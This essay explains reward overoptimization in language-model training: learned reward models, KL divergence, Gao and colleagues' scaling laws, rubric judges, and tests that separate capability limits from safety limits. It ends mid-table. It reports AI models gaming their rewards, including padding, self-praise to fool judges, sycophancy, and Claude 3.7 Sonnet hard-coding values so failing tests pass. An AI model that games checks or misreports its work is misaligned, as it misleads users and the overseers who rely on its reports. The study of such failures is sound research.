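# Reward overoptimization as a limit on capability and as a limit on safety

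## Learned rewards and overoptimization

Reward overoptimization is training a model to raise an imperfect score past the point where a higher score means better answers. Developers of language models face this problem because much of what they want from a model, such as a clear explanation or sound medical advice, has no exact test. They train against a substitute score, usually one that another model produces. The answers improve with the score for a while, but if training goes on long enough, they get worse as the score keeps rising.

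Reward overoptimization may limit how much training can improve a model at open-ended work, and it may leave bad habits in the models the public uses. These concerns are easy to confuse, and both arise from the same training procedure.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores, called rewards. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy (the rule that picks actions) is the language model itself. After "The color of the sky", the model may pick "is", which gives a new state, and then "blue", which gives another. Each action just appends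 a token, so the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The reward is missing, however, because a paragraph doesn't end in a win or a loss as a game of Go does.

Once a developer supplies a reward, training runs in a loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm is often PPO (proximal policy optimization), which restrains how much the model can change in one update. Training uses only the score, not the purpose behind it, so it strengthens whatever raises the score, whether that is careful reasoning or padding.

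### Where the reward comes from

For some tasks, a short program can score the output. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a deterministic function checks the output. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical examples. Tone and formatting do not affect an exact-match check, but programmatic verifiers still have gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation as to a guess with invented reasoning.

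Most tasks allow no such check, and there the developer needs a learned reward, meaning any reward that depends on a model's judgement. The older kind is the reward model trained on preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, the researchers took a language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and response. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to choices:

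P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Raters pick A half the time when the two scores are equal, and about 88 percent of the time when A's score is higher by 2. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. A model trained this way learns whatever predicts the choices in its data, including accidental patterns. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the superficial features that preference models tend to overfit.

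Their own proposal is a rubric reward. Each prompt gets its own list of criteria, between 7 and 20 in their datasets, and each criterion j has a weight w_j. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met (c_j = 1) or not met (c_j = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Suppose a question about chest pain has an essential criterion with weight 1.0 (the answer sends the user to emergency care), an important one with weight 0.7 (it lists the warning signs) and an optional one with weight 0.3 (it explains the likely cause). An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Gunjal and colleagues note that a programmatic verifier is the special case with one criterion and an exact check. In the general case, a model still decides whether the answer "lists the warning signs", and it can give credit too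 easily. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, calls such rewards "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". A rubric makes the standard easier to understand than a single opaque number does, but the reward is still learned.

### Measuring how far training has moved a model

To study what happens as training goes on, researchers need a measure of how much of it has taken place. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the starting model π₀. Take a response y that the trained model writes, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many responses:

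KL = average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)], for responses y from π

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical. Suppose training leaves only the kind of response that the starting model produced one time in 100, with the proportions within that group unchanged. Each remaining response is then 100 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the starting model produced that kind of response one time in 1,600, the divergence is about 7.4. Because the scale is logarithmic, a few units can represent a large change in behaviour.

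KL divergence is also used to limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model. The InstructGPT paper subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, with the stated aim of mitigating overoptimization. The reasoning is that the reward model was trained on responses like those of the starting model, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase it, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to it. Training methods also increase it at very different rates, so comparisons hold only within one method.

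### The experiment with a gold model

Researchers had seen the rise and fall with human raters before anyone had a formula for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimizing against a reward model at first improved a model's summaries, as judged by humans, and later made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Measuring that curve precisely would take an enormous number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a model in place of the human raters, and most later work on the subject builds on that design.

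*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the InstructGPT reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, preferring whichever it scored higher, to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The study used these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model has to be larger than the proxies because it stands for human preferences too complex for a network of limited size to capture, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The study then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both scores during training, using the gold score only for comparison.

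They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted the gold reward were:

- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)
- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

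α and β are constants to fit for each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several, not by deriving them from theory, and they warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula did pass a real test. They chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

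The peak of the reinforcement learning curve follows from a line of calculus. The slope of R is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when

ln d = α/β − 1.

At that distance α − β ln d equals β, so the peak height is βd. The curve returns to zero when ln d = α/β, and this distance is always e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are round numbers, not fitted values.

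| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 5.5 | 30.3 | 0.81 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The gold reward hardly changes near its peak, between KL divergences of 4 and 16, so a developer who stops training somewhat late loses little. Continuing to 54.6 erases the whole gain. The proxy score doesn't reveal this decline, since in the experiments it kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

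A better proxy raises the peak and moves it to a larger d. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed almost the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 shifts the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner on the same curve, much as ending training early would, though this result may depend on the training settings. A larger policy, of 6 billion parameters, gained less from the optimization but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one. The evidence for this last finding is weak because only two policy sizes were tested.

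Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They offer this as an interpretation of β and did not isolate the cause. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly favors responses with high noise. The gold reward then rises less than the proxy score, or half as much when noise and gold reward have equal variance, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and advised caution in extending the laws to models that can.

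Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40 percent over that five-hundredfold increase in data. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fits almost as well. Their theoretical model also implies that the KL divergence up to which optimization is worthwhile grows only with the logarithm of the data. They selected among responses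 from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

### A curve and a behaviour

Overoptimization is a property of a training run, identified by plotting the proxy reward alongside performance on the intended goal and finding the point where performance starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Reward hacking, or exploitation, is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended goal, such as padding an answer because longer answers score higher. Many writers use the terms almost interchangeably, and Wang and colleagues list overoptimization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

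However, a model can hack its reward without overoptimizing it. For example, it may learn to pad its answers while its reasoning improves. If the better reasoning outweighs the padding, the gold reward is still rising and there is no overoptimization yet, but the model is already hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and identifies hacking with growth in the bias term. Bias and true reward can grow together, so stopping at the peak of the gold curve does not guarantee a model free of exploitation.

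A falling gold score also doesn't identify a behaviour. Gao and colleagues list the answers with the highest proxy scores for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n increases. At n = 10 the top answer is "A sponge". At n = 100 it is a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. It is hard to call that a strategy, since the search has only found a response that the proxy scores too highly.

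The same riddle shows that the gold model, itself a learned reward, can score a worse answer above a better one. At n = 30,000 the winner is an answer about potholes, which the gold model scores at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge answer. This is one noisy example, so it proves little about averages.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the one between the labels and what people actually want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would have given this behavior a high score. If raters like flattery, a gold model built from their choices will probably reward it too, and sycophancy could then grow in training while the proxy and gold scores both rise. The proxy and gold model may also share errors because they resemble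 each other. In this experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture.

Researchers who study rubric rewards now often use one or more stronger judges as the gold standard, while acknowledging that these judges can also be wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a gold judge from a different model family than the training judge, which should reduce shared errors, but still warns that the gold judge "is not ground truth". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their panel of three frontier models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, strong judges with a rubric and strong judges without one disagreed about whether training had improved the model at all.

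## The two claims defined and told apart

According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post addressed to AI safety researchers, AI companies have reason to fix reward hacking both because it makes their models less usable and because it is a bottleneck on further reinforcement learning. Evidence for one of these problems is not necessarily evidence for the other, so each needs its own definition.

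The capability claim is that exploitation of learned rewards limits how much reinforcement learning can improve open-ended skills, such as writing or giving medical advice. If so, a developer whose reward is harder to exploit would get a more skilled model from the same training.

The safety claim is that exploitation remaining after training reaches users as sycophancy, evasion or deception. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Evasion means avoiding a substantive answer, or leaving out the hard part of a task, because doing so carries less risk of a low score. The claim concerns only residual exploitation, meaning exploitative behaviour still present in the released model, so even a dramatic hack in an intermediate version that the developer discards is not evidence for it.

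Neither claim follows just from rewards being imperfect. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same score. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but both claims are about what actually happens during training.

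Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offered a definition closer to practice in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly uses "hacking" for cases where a higher proxy reward lowers the true objective.

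These definitions miss cases that matter here, including one from CHERRL, the controlled environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Training with a clean judge raised a small model's score on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. When the researchers added a bonus for certain words to the judge's score, the same training raised it only to 44.4. The model still ended above its starting point, so this would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, even though the model gained only about a third as much as it did with the clean judge.

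### When a constraint binds

A cap on training matters only if training would otherwise go past it. A limit is a binding constraint if relaxing it, with all else fixed, would improve the result. If a bakery has flour for ten loaves but oven space for only six, oven space is the binding constraint, and more flour would not help.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, used this idea to set priorities for economic reform in developing countries. They assign each distortion in an economy a multiplier λ, equal to the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. λ is zero where the constraint does not bind. They advise starting where λ is largest, which may not be the largest distortion, since a very high tax on an unimportant activity does little damage. The same could hold for rewards, where the most obvious flaw in a judge may not be the one that holds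 a model back. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that the most binding constraint must be judged relative to others, because a country's skills work alongside other factors.

In language model training, the other factors include compute, the supply of prompts and the size of the model. An invented example shows how compute interacts with the reward. Let d be the amount of optimization, where each unit uses the same amount of compute. Measured quality is 10d − d² under the old reward and 10d − 0.5d² under a better one, and the developer keeps the best version it can reach with the available compute.

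| Compute allows training up to | Best quality, old reward | Best quality, better reward |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| d = 5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| d = 10 | 25 (from d = 5) | 50 |

With enough compute to reach d = 1, the reward hardly limits the result. Replacing it with the better reward adds half a point, while doubling the compute adds 7 points. With enough compute to reach d = 10, more compute does not help under the old reward, but the better reward doubles the best result. Two laboratories with different amounts of compute could therefore use the same flawed reward, disagree about whether it limits them, and both be right.

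### Tests for each claim

The definitions suggest three tests for each claim. The safety tests assume that the released model shows the behaviour and check whether exploiting the reward produced it.

| Claim | Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Divergence | Gold quality stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising | Gold quality is still rising when training ends |
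| Capability | Better reward | At equal compute, a better reward raises the peak of gold quality | The peak stays where it was |
| Capability | No substitute | No other route gives the same gain | More data, a larger model or a programmatic verifier gives the same gain at similar cost |
| Safety | Growth | The behaviour becomes more common during reward training | It was just as common beforehand |
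| Safety | Scoring | The reward scores the behaviour above the honest alternative | The honest alternative scores at least as high |
| Safety | Intervention | Changing the reward changes how often the behaviour occurs | It occurs as often under the changed reward |

Divergence is easy to observe, but it is also easy to mistake its cause. Gold quality may stall because the model is too small for the task or has already learned all it can from the prompts. The gold measure may also be flawed. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward in their language model experiment, but did not train a policy on it because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimization.

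The better-reward test helps to separate these explanations, since a model that is too small will still be too small under a better reward. CHERRL comes close to a pure version of the test, because its clean and biased runs differ only in whether the judge's score includes a bonus for self-praise. After training on instruction following, the model's score on a benchmark of that skill rose from 31.7 to 33.3 with the clean judge but fell to 23.7 with the biased one. The researchers added this flaw deliberately, so the result shows that a flaw in a judge can limit capability but leaves open whether the flaws of ordinary judges do.

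The result also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. The researchers suspect that the hacked style suits the model doing the comparing. Anyone using Arena-Hard as the gold measure would have concluded that the flawed reward was better.

"Better" also needs a careful definition. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even where the proxy and true rewards had a significant positive correlation. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not guarantee a useful signal once the policy changes. The reward has to distinguish meaningfully among the answers the policy is writing now, especially answers to the same question. A developer could therefore switch to a reward model with higher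 benchmark accuracy, see no gain, and wrongly conclude that the reward was never the limit.

The no-substitute test is the hardest for the capability claim to pass, because it covers everything else a developer might do. Researchers can compare a better reward only with alternatives already tried, so a pass is always provisional.

On the safety side, a behaviour's growth during training is weak evidence by itself, since many habits change at once when a model trains. In the scoring test, a researcher measures the incentive directly by writing a flattering answer and an honest one to the same question and comparing their rewards. Even a clear difference in reward does not prove that the model responded to it, so the intervention test, which retrains the model with the incentive added or removed and everything else unchanged, provides the strongest evidence. CHERRL added a bonus, which the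 model came to exploit in six of the eight settings. In five of those six, the behaviour became at least 40 percent more frequent within 100 training steps of its onset.

All three safety tests require access to the training process or the reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post from March 2026, explains why transcripts are not enough. It distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces an undesired behaviour because the reward scores it highly, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. A reader can spot task gaming in a transcript, but to diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation they also need to know which reward the model trained on and what the developer intended.

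METR, which evaluates frontier models, has acknowledged this gap in its own work, in a footnote that a commenter quoted under the same post. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and it treats cheating on them as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training. The post's author replied that this is plausible but unproven. Task gaming can also arise from training on perfectly labelled outcomes or on documents about reward hacking, and perhaps from persistence learned in well-specified training.

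### A ceiling and an obstacle

"A limit on safety" can mean a ceiling on how safe the released model is. For example, the developer's reward leaves some flattery in the model, and the developer releases it in that state. The phrase can also mean something that stops a release, as when OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests.

A ceiling becomes an obstacle only if the developer detects the behaviour and acts on it. Detection or action can come too late, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew. Because the safety claim is about the ceiling, a developer's record of releasing models on schedule is not evidence against it. The developer may have kept to its schedule because it never checked for the behaviour.

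### Four combinations

Both claims can be true of the same training run. In CHERRL's healthcare setting, a bonus for self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while clean training raised it to 47.4. If the model trained with the bonus had been released, its users would have received worse medical answers along with assurances that those answers were good.

The capability claim can hold without the safety claim when exploitation is too obvious for a developer to release the model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a proxy with no restraint, and its true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They say such optimization eventually produces nonsensical text, which no developer would release. With a well-chosen KL penalty, the true reward reached 16.81, a small improvement on the starting model. A developer in this position releases the restrained version, so exploitation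 limits the training but does not reach users.

The safety claim alone could hold for a laboratory that runs out of compute while its model's writing is still improving steadily. This laboratory is in the top row of the table above, where a better reward would add little to the model's skill. But flattery is easy to produce, and the model has already learned it by the time training stops, so users receive a model that flatters them.

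Neither claim holds when the reward has a flaw that the model never finds during training. In CHERRL, the judge gave a bonus for a particular output format on HealthBench and for phrases of blessing in the instruction-following setting, but the model did not exploit either bonus. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare for the model to come across, and that much longer training might have uncovered them. If so, one or both claims might have held in a longer run.

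### A toy model of a partial fix

Given these combinations, relaxing the capability limit may make the safety problem worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related mechanism. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, a machine optimizes a proxy that covers only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Spreading resources evenly gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, its optimum gives each of those √50, or about 7.1, and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1. If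 the system starts with high diversity and well-being, optimizing this proxy raises total utility at first and then lowers it. They also proved that if such optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

The earlier quality curves, whose numbers are invented, can illustrate what this means for a fix. Suppose training also causes harm equal to d², which no measurement captures, and the developer stops training when measured quality peaks. Under the old reward, the slope of the quality curve is 10 − 2d, so quality peaks at d = 5. Under the better reward, the slope is 10 − d, so quality peaks at d = 10.

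| Reward | Stops at | Measured quality | Unmeasured harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward, harm d² | d = 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Better reward, harm d² | d = 10 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Better reward, harm 0.1d² | d = 10 | 50 | 10 | +40 |

The better reward doubles quality in both cases, so it is a complete success by the developer's measurements, which don't include the harm. Yet the net value falls to −50 if the fix leaves the harm as it was, and rises to +40 if the fix also cuts the harm by nine tenths. Under these formulas, the net value is positive only if the fix cuts the harm to less than half its old rate.

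The damage comes from the extra optimization that the better reward makes worthwhile on the measured scale, not from the better reward itself. If the developer still stopped at d = 5, quality would be 37.5, harm 25 and the net value 12.5, an improvement on the old reward. Hausmann and colleagues describe the same problem in trade policy. Lowering a tariff on an intermediate good normally helps, but if a tariff also protects the final good made from it, cheaper inputs encourage more production of a final good that was already too profitable to make, and welfare can fall.

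Measuring the harm would also solve the problem. A developer who could see net value would stop the run with the old reward at d = 2.5, for a net value of 12.5, and the run with the better reward at about d = 3.3, for 16.7. The better reward would then be an improvement even if it had no effect on the harm.

The result depends on how harm grows. If harm levelled off at 25 after d = 5, the better reward would bring a net value of 25 without changing the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect things to get worse because of competition for resources, but it is not obvious that accuracy and candour compete in that way inside a language model. The toy model shows only that measured quality can reach a better peak in a worse model.

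### Hard cases

Padding that earns higher marks from a judge supports the capability claim only if it replaces better content and gold quality stalls. It can be hard to catch early because length often accompanies good content. In CHERRL, the model took up a rewarded feature sooner when that feature already tended to occur in successful answers. In the instruction-following setting, it began exploiting favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, around step 116, and self-praise, which was less common in them, around step 478.

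Padding is mostly a nuisance for users, and it is not sycophancy, evasion or deception unless it conceals something. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models produced verbose self-evaluations to fool rubric verifiers. A closing paragraph that falsely claims the answer meets every requirement is both padding and deception.

Suppose raters cannot check a calculation and give high marks to a confident explanation. Scores rise while accuracy stalls and users are misled, so the same behaviour is evidence for both claims. The divergence test will not detect this if the gold measure comes from the same raters, so someone has to check the answers against the correct ones.

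A wrong answer may also be an ordinary mistake. The scoring test can help distinguish such a mistake from exploitation of the reward. If the reward scores a confident error higher than an honest "I'm not sure", training favours the error. If the honest admission scores higher, ignorance is a better explanation than exploitation.

**Hard-coded test results.** Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to make a program for fine-tuning language models run faster on particular hardware. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the model made the program seven times faster. When further changes failed some tests of the program's calculations, it wrote specific values into the code to make the tests pass. Because a program checked the work, the case is not direct evidence that learned rewards limit capability. It does support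 the safety claim if a user receives such code believing it works. Anthropic also traced the model's habit of writing special cases for tests to reward hacking during training, a link that a transcript alone could not establish.

A model declines to explain how to dispose of old medicines. If its learned reward scores a refusal above a careful answer, this is evasion. But if the developer decided that the model should refuse all questions about medicines, the reward matches the intention and the fault lies in the developer's policy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as a strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour, so a refusal the developer intended does not qualify. The refusal might also come from a separate filter outside the model. In that case, the intervention test would show that the reward is not the cause, because retraining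 with a different reward would leave the refusals in place.

### What evidence from programmatic verifiers can show

The hard-coded tests are typical of the public evidence. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that most publicly shared evidence of reward hacking comes from programming, though its author could not tell whether models hack less elsewhere or people have discussed it less. Much of the available evidence concerns unit tests, while the capability claim concerns learned rewards.

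The two claims can arguably be treated together. Wang and colleagues argue that every reward, whether it comes from people, a model or a program, compresses a complicated aim into a simpler score, and that this compression matters more than the reward's source. On that view, a model exploiting a unit test and a model exploiting a judge are doing the same kind of thing.

Their classification also shows where the similarity ends. They associate verbosity and sycophancy with training on human or AI preferences, fabricated reasoning with verifiable rewards, and the rewriting of tests with agents that can use tools. Unit tests don't reward flattery, so even extensive evidence about them cannot establish how much a model will flatter. Repairs also differ, because a programmer can often fix a particular flaw in a test, whereas a learned reward may be slightly wrong across a vast range of answers.

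Evidence from programmatic verifiers can therefore support general claims about mechanism, such as that reinforcement learning finds flaws in a score and amplifies the behaviour that exploits them. It can also count directly towards the safety claim when a released model misleads users about its work. It cannot establish quantities for learned rewards, such as where gold quality peaks or how much a fix helps, until an experiment with a learned reward reproduces them. For the capability claim, a verifier matters mainly as a possible substitute for a learned reward. If a developer can build a verifier that teaches the same skill, the claim fails the no-substitute test for that skill.

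Inferring bad conduct in general from cheating on code requires more caution. Some researchers have reported emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit learned in training spreads into broad misbehaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a contrary result, in which a model that took misaligned actions showed no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on a subset of the evaluations that researchers had used to detect such spread. Results on a subset cannot rule out the spread, but they show that a hack in one setting does not automatically predict sycophancy or deception in another.

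## Experiments on the capability claim

The better-reward test requires two training runs that differ only in the quality of the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, published such a comparison in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on rubric rewards for open-ended questions. One pair of runs used 12,519 medical prompts and another used 19,806 science prompts. The runs in each pair differed only in whether a weak or a strong judge marked the rubric criteria.

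The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and was not used in training. On answers from the starting model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Most of its errors were in giving too much credit, the kind a policy can exploit. In science, it gave credit that the panel did not give on 19.8 percent of criteria, and withheld credit that the panel gave on only 4.4 percent.

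### The exploitation rate

When a judge's score rises, part of the rise may reflect better answers and part may be undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

(weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits).

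If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of that, the rate is 40 percent.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credit. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score peaked at or near the end. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar rise and fall with a different gold judge, but it is not a fully independent replication because it also comes from Scale AI and also uses GPT-4o-mini as the training judge.

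The rate can rise even if the model exploits the judge no more than before. Suppose every 25 steps add 4 units of false credit and 6 units of real improvement, which makes the rate 40 percent. If real improvement later drops to 2 units while false credit stays at 4, the rate rises to 67 percent. Because the rate covers only the latest stretch of training, it is best read alongside the panel's score.

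The exploitation rates under the strong judge need more caution, because the panel may be wrong as often as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge did just as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds, since a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fails no better than the strong judge's marks matched the experts overall. Some of the 15 to 28 percent may therefore be correct credit that the panel wrongly rejected. The rise in exploitation under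 the weak judge is harder to explain this way, because the panel's errors would have had to increase during training.

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 false credits, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, such as one that gave a recommendation but omitted a second required condition. In 35 percent it treated something implied as stated, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The model seems to have steadily exploited the judge's existing leniency more than it found new ways to fool the judge.

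### What the stronger judge gained

As an outside measure, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| Training step | Weak-judge run | Strong-judge run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 50 | 0.2445 | 0.2447 |
| 100 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | 0.2925 (peak) | 0.3029 |
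| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 (peak) |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

The weak-judge run's score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the run lost 25 percent of its gain, but the paper's scores give 19 percent (0.0152 out of 0.0782). The strong-judge run peaked later and kept nearly all of its gain. Its peak gain over the starting model was about a third larger than the weak-judge run's, so the capability claim passes the better-reward test on this benchmark.

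At step 50 the two runs were level, so a developer with compute for only 50 steps would have seen no reason to pay for the stronger judge. By step 100 the strong-judge run was ahead, well before the weak-judge run began to decline. At step 450 the gap was 0.039. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have recovered 0.015 of that, and most of the rest is improvement that training with the weak judge never produced.

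Finding the peak doesn't necessarily require a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this "self-internalization gap" was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but stopping then doesn't provide the improvement that a better judge would have brought.

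The comparison is an imperfect test of the capability claim because a weak judge is both easier to exploit and less informative. Random marking errors slow learning even if the model doesn't exploit the judge, so the lower peak may come partly from noise.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The fault described so far is what Mahmoud and colleagues call verifier failure, in which the judge (their "verifier") credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Rubric incompleteness is a different fault, in which the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something that matters. For example, the chest-pain rubric described earlier has no criterion against false statements, so an answer could meet all three criteria, add a dangerous drug dose and still get full marks.

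To look for this, the researchers compared the final strong-judge medical model with its starting point on 500 prompts. The same three frontier models judged each pair of answers, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

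| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

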